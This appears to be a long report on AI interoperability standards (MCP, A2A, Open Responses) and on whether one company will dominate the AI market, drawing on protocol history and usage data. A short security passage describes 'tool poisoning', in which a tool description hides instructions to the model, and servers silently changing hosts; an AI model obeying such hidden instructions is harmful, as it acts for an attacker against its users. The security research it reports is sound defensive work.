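By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads had quadrupled that year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit each time they test a program. The number of servers is also a weak measure of use. In August the public registry listed 21,643 servers, but the median one had a single star (a user's bookmark) on GitHub. Claude's directory, which is more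 selective, lists just over 950.

Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month, which is some evidence of real use.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare welcomed the July version of MCP, which Anthropic and OpenAI already supported. A developer can therefore write one connection to a tool and use it with most of the leading suppliers, so MCP meets the test for a common standard in the tools-and-agents layer. This part of Cusick's forecast has come true in less than two years. MCP may still fade, as CORBA did despite wide industry backing, but it has Microsoft's support, which CORBA lacked.

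### Agents that hire other agents

MCP connects an agent to tools, and a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to one another. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Suppose the shop uses its agent to book a parcel collection through a courier company's agent. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains how this would work. The courier publishes an "Agent Card", a file at a standard web address that lists what its agent can do and how to log in. The shop's agent reads the card and sends a message. The courier's agent can answer at once or open a task, which the shop's agent can follow as its status moves from "submitted" to "working" and "completed". If the courier needs the parcel's weight, the status changes to "input required" and the task pauses.

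The shop's agent gets no information about how the courier's agent makes decisions or which tools the courier's agent uses, so a company can offer an agent to outsiders without revealing its internal systems.

IBM had a competing protocol but merged it into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026. By November it had reached version 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was in its final round of testing. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud services.

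A2A seems to be used much less than MCP. According to Rijo, only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. More than 150 organisations supported it in July 2025, according to Dubach. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) gave the same figure the following April, and so did the project in August. Either few organisations joined in that year or nobody updated the number.

The division of labour between the two protocols may not last. MCP now has an extension called Tasks, which lets a tool accept a long job while the application checks on its progress, much as an agent does in A2A. The foundation hosts both protocols, so it could merge them or keep their roles separate, but developers might also end up with two ways of doing the same thing.

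### Copying OpenAI's interface

A different standard is developing for how applications communicate with models. To send a question to a model, a program must follow the format of that model's programming interface, or API. Many developers already knew OpenAI's format, so other companies copied it to let customers keep their existing code.

The copying was never complete. Anthropic's interface puts the user's question in a field called `messages`, while Google's uses `contents` and `parts` (Jones, *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*, 2026). A developer who wants to offer both has to maintain separate code for each and update it whenever either company changes its interface.

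In October 2026 OpenAI gave Open Responses, a shared format based on one of its own interfaces, to the foundation. Databricks, a data company, already accepts requests in this format for Claude and Google's Gemini, and translates them into each supplier's own format. This is Farrell and Simcoe's converter route, so model interfaces don't yet have a common standard by the test used for tools, but they would if Anthropic and Google accepted the shared format directly.

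Converters also have trouble with new features. If Google adds a function that the shared format doesn't support, a developer has to wait for an extension or write code for Google alone. Open Responses lets suppliers add their own extensions under separate names. This leaves them room to innovate, but applications that use these extensions can become dependent on one supplier.

### Faults in working servers

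A widely used protocol can still work badly. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan examined the whole public MCP registry and scanned the code of 14,353 servers for signs of security weaknesses. After checking a sample of the results by hand to correct for false alarms, he estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a serious weakness. The most common problem was that servers accepted network requests without properly checking who had sent them. The scan found no obvious cases of "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, although it would have missed well-disguised cases.

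Kraishan's findings on compatibility are more worrying. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed the description, software package or web address they advertised. About 41% had made at least one such change without changing any identifier, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

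The registry also does not record the tools themselves. If the shop changed `stock_level` to count boxes of kettles instead of single kettles, the registry would not show the change, and the model would still treat the number as a count of single kettles.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 working servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. This is far above Kraishan's figure, partly because Padilla tested servers that anyone could reach, while many in the registry run on the user's own computer. A server without OAuth may also have other protection, such as a secret key. Padilla found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which suggests that many were experiments.

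Ordinary faults matter too. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorted 833 discussions of faults from 473 projects. It also surveyed 55 practitioners, 69% of whom recognised mismatches between the expected and actual form of data. Some servers reported success when they had done the wrong thing. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) covered 407 problems and found that configuration mistakes were the most common. Both studies started from reported problems, so they don't show how often faults occur.

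### Two lessons from older protocols

Developers were arguing in 2025 about whether MCP's loose design would help or harm it, and both sides appealed to history. Anil Dash (2025), in *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, was enthusiastic even though he thought the specification mediocre and "very nearly just a vague set of ideas". Dash had worked on open standards with the teams behind early blogging software. In his experience, the protocols that succeed are slightly under-specified and quickly adopted by everybody. HTML became universal even though it lacked many things, and podcasts work in any app for a similar reason.

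On this view, a company that changes a shared interface makes it worse, even if the change is meant as an improvement, because other developers have to spend time dealing with any difference. Dash recalls that it was hard to persuade talented colleagues to copy the ordinary ChatGPT interface, including its inconsistencies, instead of designing a better one.

Julien Simon, in *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices*, drew the opposite lesson. RPC, or remote procedure call, is the general name for what CORBA, SOAP and MCP all do, which is to let one program call another across a network. Simon went through the main RPC systems since 1982 and listed what MCP's designers had left out:

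- CORBA generated matching code for every programming language from one definition. MCP's kits for different languages were written separately, so they could handle the same data differently.
- REST let any copy of a server answer any request, and let applications reuse earlier answers. MCP relied on sessions and had no such reuse.
- SOAP came with contracts that a program could read and check. MCP had only basic descriptions of data, and a tool's interface could change without warning.
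- Google's gRPC let engineers trace one request through several services. With MCP they had to search each service's records by hand.

Simon rejected the usual reply that some free add-on would fill each gap. If five add-ons handle logins, companies have to choose between them, and two tools that both use MCP may no longer work together. He expected companies to build private solutions as they reached MCP's limits, which would bring back the fragmentation MCP was supposed to prevent.

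Many of Simon's complaints were about the June 2025 version, and the maintainers have since addressed several of them. The July 2026 version dropped sessions, let applications reuse lists of tools, standardised the labels used for tracing and allowed much fuller descriptions of data. His complaint about changing tools still applies, as Kraishan's census shows.

Dash was right about adoption. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP without waiting for a better specification, and the private alternatives that Simon feared have not stopped it from growing. But Dash's examples are all standards that succeeded, and CORBA's vague rules for registering objects did not help it. HTML and MCP had other advantages, since they were free and a developer could get something working in an afternoon.

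Simon's examples have a similar weakness, because CORBA and SOAP had many of the features he wanted and developers still left them for simpler methods. Those features matter to a bank whose agent makes thousands of calls a day, but they didn't decide which protocol became common. The table compares the main faults that Henning found in CORBA with MCP in late 2026.

| CORBA's fault | Does MCP share it? |
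|---|---|
| Large interfaces that were hard to use | Mostly not. A call is a short piece of text. |
| Separate firewall openings for each service | No. Remote servers use ordinary HTTP. |
| Licences costing thousands of dollars per developer | No. The software kits are free. |
| Specifications that nobody had implemented | Less so. Since July 2026 a proposed standard has needed a matching test before it becomes final. |
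| A committee that kept every member's features | Not so far. The maintainers have marked three features for removal and moved another into an optional extension. |
| Upgrades that meant replacing every program together | Partly. The July 2026 version broke older code, but features now stay for at least 12 months after the maintainers mark them for removal. |
| Poor security | Yes. The first version had no standard login method, and many servers still lack one. |

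MCP avoids the faults that made CORBA expensive to adopt but shares some of those that made it hard to run. That is a good position for a young protocol because its maintainers can add security later, while CORBA's committee could not easily shrink its large standard. A2A has also had early problems. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* warns that the first stable version changed the message format, so a program that checks for the status "working" now receives "TASK_STATE_WORKING" and may not recognise it.

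Dubach offers USB-C as a warning about the next few years. Everyone adopted the same plug, but cables and devices supported such different speeds and power levels that two could fit together and still not work properly. Something similar has already happened on a small scale with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server can return a result as ordinary content, structured data or both, which has led to "diverging implementations", according to the protocol's November 2026 roadmap. The maintainers plan to redesign this part of the protocol.

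### Why models are still not interchangeable

Suppose the shop has connected its 50 tools through MCP and wants to replace one company's model with another's. It can keep all 50 servers, but it can't assume the new model will do the same work, because the protocol covers how a model connects to a tool, not how the model decides what to do with it.

The shop may have told its agent to check the stock before promising a delivery date. The old model might call `stock_level` every time, while the new one might rely on a number from earlier in the conversation. Both would follow the protocol. Open Responses doesn't solve this either, because it standardises the format of a request without changing the model.

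Prompts, the written instructions that developers give to models, are only partly portable. In October 2026 Anthropic gave the Agentic AI Foundation the Agent Skills format, which packages instructions, scripts and other files for an agent to load when needed. The foundation presents the format as a way to carry specialist knowledge between products (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The files can move, but developers often adjust their wording to suit one model, and another model may need different wording.

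Memory is even less portable. An agent that has worked for the shop for a year may have stored notes about its suppliers, its customers and mistakes to avoid. None of the foundation's ten projects is a format for moving such notes to a rival vendor's agent, and A2A is designed to keep each agent's memory private.

The rules about permissions are also unfinished. MCP's login process is designed for a person at a browser who can approve access. But an agent may be working while its user is asleep, or may have started smaller agents that should each have less access than it does. For now, many servers use keys that someone has pasted in or access tokens that stay valid for a long time. The MCP roadmap includes a new working group to give agents their own identities and let users delegate limited authority to them.

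A shared protocol therefore saves a company from rewriting its connections when it switches models, but the company must still test the new model, adjust its instructions and rebuild its memory. This remaining work may be small for a simple task such as looking up stock, but for an agent that approves refunds or changes the company's software, it could easily be more than the work of rewriting the connections.

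### Formal standards

MCP and A2A are de facto standards, even though they have written specifications and a neutral foundation. Formal standards bodies are also working on AI. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) writes that new groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly. Flanagan compared the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains internet protocols, and found less duplication than one might expect.

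The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, has so far published mostly guidance on agents. In October 2026 it issued Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second in a series of blog posts on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. The same month, NIST and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity and notifying the government when an agent breaks out of its limits. In November NIST released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

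Other formal standards cover how companies manage AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and checks. In 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In the United States, minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 under a voluntary accord with the White House.

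None of these would by itself make Cusick's claim about standards come true, because the claim is about shared interfaces. Two companies can follow the same rules on testing and record-keeping and still sell agents that can't exchange messages. Industry has moved much faster on shared interfaces. MCP went through five versions in its first 20 months, and A2A took 11 months to go from announcement to a stable version.

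The comparison is a little unfair to the formal bodies. Programmers can see within minutes whether two programs exchange messages correctly, but it takes much longer to agree on what counts as adequate human oversight of an AI system. Developers can also leave a mistake in a protocol to be fixed in the next version, whereas an error in a standard that supports a law may affect whether a company can sell its product.

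Governments have also backed standards that lost. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a careful design for computer networks, called OSI, in 1983, and the American government began to enforce its use in 1990. By 1994 the internet's protocols had clearly won, because working versions were freely available and came with many computers. A formal standard meant to replace MCP today would also have to compete with working versions that are already freely available.

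Formal standards bodies are more likely to supply parts for MCP than to replace it. The protocol already runs over HTTP, uses OAuth for logins and follows a World Wide Web Consortium format for tracing. Its maintainers plan to coordinate with the IETF on agent identity, and NIST has joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member.

MCP's development is also becoming slower and more formal. Its maintainers have adopted a six-month release cycle, with a deadline for changes two and a half months before each release. They have postponed the next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

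## Will one company take most of the AI market?

Common standards such as MCP make it easier to change suppliers. Whether they can stop one company from taking most of the market depends on why customers choose it. Customers might choose a product because many other people already use it, because it is better, or because its supplier controls something they need. Standards are a strong defence against dominance in the first case, but a weak one in the other two.

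### How a small lead can decide a market

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which products improve as more people adopt them. A simple version has two products, A and B. Half of the users prefer A by an amount *d*, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one product permanently. Each adopter of a product adds *s* to its value for later users.

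With *a* earlier users of A and *b* earlier users of B, someone who prefers B compares these two values:

Value of A = s × a

Value of B = d + s × b

Someone who prefers B chooses A if s × (a − b) is greater than *d*, so A must lead by more than d/s users. If *d* is 10 and *s* is 0.5, the threshold is 20. While the lead is 20 or less, everyone chooses the one they prefer. Once it reaches 21, people who prefer B also choose A. Each new user then widens the lead, so B never gets another user.

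A's lead over its rival goes up or down by one with each new user, like a coin toss, until one product is 21 users ahead. This is certain to happen eventually, and on average it takes 21², or 441, users. A chance run of people who like A can win it the whole market, even if it is no better than its rival. An observer who knows everyone's tastes still can't predict the winner, and a small tax or subsidy won't dislodge that product afterwards.

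Arthur thought that petrol cars might have beaten steam cars in this way. An earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes how petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. Steam might have done as well or better with the same development.

But in Arthur's model, both products can survive if extra adopters eventually stop improving them. This may well apply to AI, since the ten-thousandth company to build on an AI model probably teaches its developer much less than the tenth did. Users in Arthur's model also choose only once, as if buying a machine, whereas many AI customers pay by the token and can choose again next month. And nobody owns either product in Arthur's model, so no company can cut the price of the losing one to help it catch up.

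### What compatibility changes

Now suppose that A and B are compatible, so that users of either product benefit from the users of both. The adopter benefit is then s × (a + b) for both products, so it cancels out when someone compares them. A person who prefers B by 10 still prefers it by 10 when A has a million more users. Nobody switches, so the market no longer tips, and each product ends up with about half of it. This links two parts of Cusick's forecast, common standards and a less winner-take-all outcome.

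Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, reached a similar result for companies that decide how much to sell. If their products are incompatible, several outcomes are possible, including one where a single company makes all the sales because customers expected it to. If all the products are compatible, the only stable outcome is equal shares. This assumes that the companies have the same costs and that customers see no other differences between the products.

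Katz and Shapiro, like Klemperer, expect large companies to resist compatibility and smaller ones to favour it. OpenAI is a large company but adopted Anthropic's protocol, perhaps because it didn't see connections to tools as its main advantage.

AI products are only partly compatible. A customer that changes models can keep its MCP servers but has to adjust its instructions and rebuild its agents' memory. If a fraction *c* of the adopter benefit carries over between products, the threshold rises from d/s to d/(s × (1 − c)). With *c* at 80%, A needs a lead of more than 100 users instead of 20. Partial compatibility therefore makes tipping less likely but still possible.

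A common standard does not stop a company from winning on quality. If a company improves its product so much that everyone prefers it, that company takes the whole market with or without a standard, much as Google did in search.

The theory can also overstate the risk that a market without common standards will tip to one company. In *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering*, Simcoe and Watson (2016) point to many prominent markets where incompatible products have competed for years, including computer operating systems and instant messaging.

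### Training costs, computing power and learning

The most familiar argument for concentration is that high training costs favour companies with more customers. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the cost, while a company with 10 million needs $100. The larger company can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model.

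High fixed costs limit how many suppliers a market can support, but that number can be more than one. Suppose each company must spend $10 billion a year to stay competitive, and customers together pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. The market can then support at most four companies. If both amounts double, the limit is still four. Training costs therefore lead to a monopoly only if they grow much faster than the market.

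In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a pattern on OpenRouter that fits this argument. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. By December 2025 it had offered closed models from ten developers, meaning models that only their developer or its partners can run. That number had not changed since April. The number of developers of open-weight models had risen to 75, although many of them adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one from scratch.

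Computing power can make a company's lead self-reinforcing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which access to chips leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more chips. The largest companies can also reserve scarce capacity years in advance and bundle their models with products people already use, as Google has done by building Gemini into its search engine, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. The article reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how strong these effects are.

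Learning from use also favours companies that already have customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what the customer learns. A customer that builds a coding assistant on one model learns where the model fails, which instructions work and how to test the results. Much of this knowledge is little use with another model, so staying becomes easier than switching.

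A customer's experience with a model encourages that customer to stay but, unlike Arthur's adopter benefit, doesn't make the model more attractive to the next customer. It could therefore preserve the shares of three or four suppliers as easily as the lead of one. Learning by the developer is more likely to produce a single winner, because an improvement to the model benefits every customer.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

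Several model companies also sell applications, so they compete with customers who build on their models. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, an Anthropic co-founder explained that it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a competitor.

Economists call it "vertical foreclosure" when a supplier uses its control of an input to weaken competitors in the next layer of a market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a less obvious form, in which the supplier keeps selling to those competitors but gives them slower responses, lower limits on input length or fewer features.

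A model company can profit from slowing down a competitor that builds on its model, but only if enough of the competitor's users switch to the company's own tool. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company earns $20 a month from each user of its own coding tool and $5 a month in fees for each user of the competitor's. If it slows the competitor down and 1,000 people leave the competitor's tool, it loses $5,000 a month in fees. If 400 of them move to its own tool, it gains $8,000 a month and is better off. If only 200 do, it gains $4,000 and is worse off.

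The calculation changes if the competitor can switch to another model. If it has 10,000 users and moves them all to another supplier, the model company loses $50,000 a month in fees. Besanson accepts that routing software, which lets an application send requests to any of several models, therefore weakens the incentive to discriminate. The incentive is strongest where an application depends heavily on one model's features.

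Besanson judged that in April 2026 Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to favour their own products. Anthropic's incentives were strong mainly in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on Claude. These rankings are only illustrative, because Besanson had to estimate many of the inputs and the model includes just one supplier.

A supplier is harder to bypass when it keeps its best model from most customers. Besanson cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release Claude Opus 4.7 while restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview. A company may have good safety reasons for such a restriction, but a competitor without access is still at a disadvantage.

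Foreclosure, where a model company favours its own applications over those of rivals, is a serious risk for independent application companies. It is less likely to lead to a single winner among models, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all do it and still compete with one another.

### A laboratory that automates its own research

Automating AI research could produce a single winner more directly. If a laboratory's models can do most of its research, better models will find further improvements sooner. Some people expect that the first laboratory to reach this point will gain a permanent lead.

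Suppose two laboratories progress along the same path, one six months behind the other. If their models' capability doubles every year, the follower's models are about 71% as capable as the leader's. If automation cuts the doubling time to three months, the follower's models are only 25% as capable. In both cases, the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader.

The delay itself will grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower won't get six months later. For example, the leader might use its higher income to buy most of the available chips, or start keeping secret the kinds of methods that followers used to copy. The claim about automated research therefore depends partly on the ordinary arguments about money and computing power. Even a fixed delay could give the leader most of the market if customers would pay only for the best model.

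In 2025 most customers did not use the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that in December, 90% of use on OpenRouter went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on a combined index of tests, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Translation and trivia needed much less ability than programming. Customers might become more demanding if the gap between models were much wider.

Followers were also catching up faster. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured how long the best open model took to match the best closed one on a test of graduate-level science questions. The average delay fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. These figures show that a leading laboratory could not keep its lead for long just by being first. However, test scores do not directly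 measure usefulness, and the figures are too old to show what happens when models do much of the research.

Common standards would not stop one laboratory from taking most of the market if it got far ahead of its rivals, because its customers could switch but would have no reason to.

### Use and revenue

The leading developer on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens reached 50% early in the year. Google then took the lead with just over 40%, and xAI overtook both after releasing a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none had existed in February. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still described frequent changes among the leading models and developers in the study's 2026 journal version.

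Revenue was more concentrated. Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its price. The table gives their figures for the week of 14 September 2025. Shares are percentages of the total for the ten largest developers.

| Company | Revenue through OpenRouter | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2,700,000 | 62% |
| Google | $831,000 | 19% |
| OpenAI | $359,000 | 8% |
| xAI | $348,000 | 8% |
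| DeepSeek | $76,000 | 2% |

These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 4,300. Anthropic had more than half of the revenue in a week when xAI's cheap model had a large share of the tokens. Akimitsu's much lower index for July 2026 measures use, so revenue that month could also have been more concentrated than use.

The test for a single winner requires several years of dominance, far more than one week on one platform. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build applications, and programming made up nearly half of its use. OpenAI's share there is probably low because customers buy from it directly.

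The market also looks more concentrated within each kind of work. In 2025 the HHI was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, according to Demirer and colleagues. It was much lower for all uses combined because different developers led in different fields.

### New customers and loyal ones

Frequent changes of market leader don't prove that customers switch easily. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. When usage grows almost 68-fold in 15 months, a company can keep all its customers and still lose the lead because rivals win more of the new usage.

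Demirer and colleagues looked for switching more directly by comparing the use of popular models in the 20 days before and after a new release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seems to have attracted new use without reducing use of other models.

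These comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as a large customer arriving in the same week. But they suggest that many customers upgraded within one company's range instead of moving to whichever model was best. In Arthur's terms, *d* was large. A large *d* makes it harder for any one company to win every customer, and it lets each company charge its loyal customers more.

The evidence on multihoming (using more than one model) is mixed. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. Fradkin's later study with Demirer also examined business customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The share of these customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most customers that used several models still sent more than 90% of their requests to one model, so Demirer and colleagues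 concluded that they were mainly experimenting.

Most of the models that Azure's customers used in that period came from OpenAI. The study counted a company as multihoming if it used two OpenAI models, even though it had only one supplier, but not if it used only one OpenAI model through Azure and Claude through Amazon. The Azure figures are therefore a poor measure of how many suppliers customers have. Two of the study's authors work at Microsoft and Fradkin also works at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

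A customer can benefit from a second supplier without using it much, because being able to switch gives the customer some bargaining power. OpenRouter sells this ability for a 5.5% fee. Its customers write one integration, which lets them choose among hundreds of models and name a backup in case their usual one fails.

### The claim that closed models take 96% of revenue

In *From open internet to open intelligence*, a speech published by Brookings in 2026, Wheeler says that closed models capture about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. The figures come from Nagle and Yue's study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, in which open models averaged 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of estimated revenue.

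OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for running language models through programming interfaces. The study leaves out chatbot subscriptions and cannot count open models that companies run on their own machines, so it may understate the use of open models. But Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter's users are more willing than most to use open models.

Wheeler attributes the dominance of closed models to lock-in. Nagle and Yue suggest several explanations, including switching costs, trust in well-known brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but say they can't separate them. They found that some customers chose closed models that were more expensive and scored worse than an open alternative. They estimate that switching could have saved customers worldwide $24.8 billion in 2025. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from 1% of the market and assumes that only price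 and test scores matter.

The 96% combines the shares of several competing companies that sell closed models, so it shows that customers paid for closed models, not that one company was winning.

The figures are also out of date. Demirer and colleagues put open models' share of tokens at 45% in August 2025 and 25% in December, although they write in their introduction that it stayed below 30%. In a more recent but undated post, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz reports that open-weight models had reached 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter could classify. If they still cost about a sixth as much as closed models, they would account for only about a quarter of the revenue.

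### What falling prices do to the leaders

Open-weight models are cheap because many companies can run the same one. Sixteen suppliers offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones with the same test scores.

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen very fast. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports a fall of around 90% in the first 16 months. Both figures can be right if the price fell at a much faster rate after that.

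The average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Most closed models kept their launch price, and their successors often cost the same. Competition has therefore cut the price of older capabilities far more than the price of the newest ones.

The Toulouse economists' model gives a reason to expect this to continue. When a cheap open-weight model arrives, customers with simple needs adopt it, and those with the most valuable work stay with the expensive closed model. Its supplier does best by cutting prices for customers in the middle. Open-weight models thus limit what anyone can charge for ordinary work, while the leading laboratories keep the customers who pay the most.

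### A rule against discrimination

Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid model companies from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality. A model company could not cut off a customer for competing with it, slow its service to competitors while giving its own applications priority, or use customers' data to copy their products. Railway, telegraph and telephone companies had to follow similar rules. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already restricts such conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

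One difficulty is telling discrimination from good engineering. Anthropic can design Claude and Claude Code together, so they may work better in combination even if every customer gets the same service. Besanson, who proposes a similar rule, acknowledges that discrimination in quality is hard to observe. An inspector could compare response times for identical requests, but would find it much harder to judge whether a new feature unfairly favours the company's own product.

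Model companies also need to be able to refuse dangerous customers and restrict risky abilities for safety reasons. The word "unjust" allows this, but companies could also use it as an excuse to exclude competitors. Besanson would make them disclose how they decide who gets access to restricted models.

The rule could also raise prices, because a company that has to offer every customer the same discount may decide to offer none. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they modelled a law that forces a developer to be fully open about how to adapt its AI model. Without the law, the developer may charge little at first so that customers gain experience with its model and stay. If the law makes it easy to leave, the low price is no longer profitable, so the developer raises it. In some cases, customers adapt the model less than before and total welfare falls. The effect can disappear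 if customers can take their experience to another model.

The same economic model partly justifies companies owning both an AI model and an application. The application's makers no longer pay a fee for the AI model, so they invest more in adapting it. Consumers gain if experience with one AI model is valuable enough, but they can lose if it isn't, because the application is tied to an AI model that may not be the best. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor could therefore help or harm consumers.

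A narrow rule against cutting off competitors' access to a laboratory's models looks easier to defend than a broad duty to give them access of equal quality, because a cut-off is easy to see and can quickly put a small company out of business. Either rule would mainly protect competition among applications and would do little to stop a laboratory with better models from taking most of the market.

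### One supplier, or three or four

A market without a single winner can still have very little competition. Katz and Shapiro's model gives a rough idea of how the number of suppliers affects prices. If there are no network benefits and suppliers don't coordinate their prices, *n* equal suppliers charge A/(n + 1) above their costs, where *A* is the most that any customer would pay above cost. The markup is half of *A* with one supplier, a quarter with three and a fifth with four.

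Nvidia already dominates the market for AI chips, and shared protocols for tools and agents don't change that. Cloud computing is an oligopoly led by three companies.

An oligopoly is also the most likely outcome for the most advanced models. Ramzanali and Wheeler already describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant three. These companies' customers have different needs, and open-weight models limit prices for simpler work. Fixed costs make it hard for many more companies to join the three. One of them would most plausibly take over by gaining a lasting lead from automated research. There may also be less competition than the number of models suggests because, as Marciniak points out, several models can depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

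One company looks unlikely to take most of the market for tools and agents while the leading suppliers support the same protocol. The greater risk is that model companies will buy or squeeze out independent toolmakers, leaving customers to choose among three or four complete sets of products.

The answer depends on the application. A company could dominate translation or coding but have little of the market for legal or medical software. Consumer chatbots are probably the most likely to have a single winner, because people rarely pay by the token, often use whatever their phone or browser offers, and may not want to lose what a chatbot remembers about them. The OpenRouter and Azure data cover business use through programming interfaces, so they can't show whether one consumer chatbot is taking over.

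## How well past booms predict later ones

Cusick based his forecast on one earlier boom, but at least a dozen earlier markets offer some evidence. The table compares them on the three testable parts of his forecast. Years run from the date in the first column, which is the boom's peak or crash, or the start of competition if the market had neither.

| Market | Fewer vendors? | Common standard? | No dominant seller? |
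|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system shells (1986) | Yes, starting within 1 year; the four leaders lasted 12 to 33 years | No; formal rule standards came after 24 and 29 years | Yes |
| Lisp machines (1986) | Yes, within 7 years | Already published | Unclear; 58% leader in 1986, later shares unknown |
| CORBA products (1999) | Yes, within 7 years | Already published, then faded | Unknown |
| Application servers (1999) | Unclear | Yes, within 2 years, except for Microsoft | Yes; largest share 41% after 13 years |
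| Web search (2000) | Unknown | Already in use | No; Google passed 50% within 8 years |
| Web servers (1995) | Unknown | Already in use | Yes; the leading programs were free |
| Online shops (2000) | Unknown | Already in use | Yes; Amazon under 40% after 21 years |
| American railways (1873) | Yes, within about 30 years | Yes, after 13 years | Yes nationally, often not locally |
| American electricity (1932) | Unknown | Yes, by the 1940s | No within each region |
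| Telecoms carriers (2000) | Yes, within 3 years | Already in use | Unknown |
| Self-driving cars (2021) | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown; only funding shares available |
| Deep-learning frameworks (2015) | Yes, within 7 years | Yes, within 7 years | Yes; the products are free |

Only deep-learning frameworks clearly met all three parts of the forecast within ten years. The number of vendors fell in six of the twelve markets, and the other six are unknown or unclear. This count may make consolidation look more common than it was, because bankruptcies and takeovers leave better records than small companies that carry on as before.

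The evidence that booms produce standards is weaker than it looks, because several markets already had standards. Search engines, online shops and telecoms carriers inherited the internet's protocols, and Common Lisp appeared two years before the Lisp machine boom peaked. Only application servers and frameworks clearly gained a new standard within ten years.

Google's dominance of search most clearly contradicts the claim about winners. The other results depend on how one defines the market. For example, no company had half of the application-server market, but IBM had four-fifths of the neighbouring market for message-oriented middleware.

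### Few cases, with shared causes

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all technology booms end with fewer vendors. If booms don't affect one another, the chance that three out of three do so is p³. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would give such a result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that remains is the one for which p³ = 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

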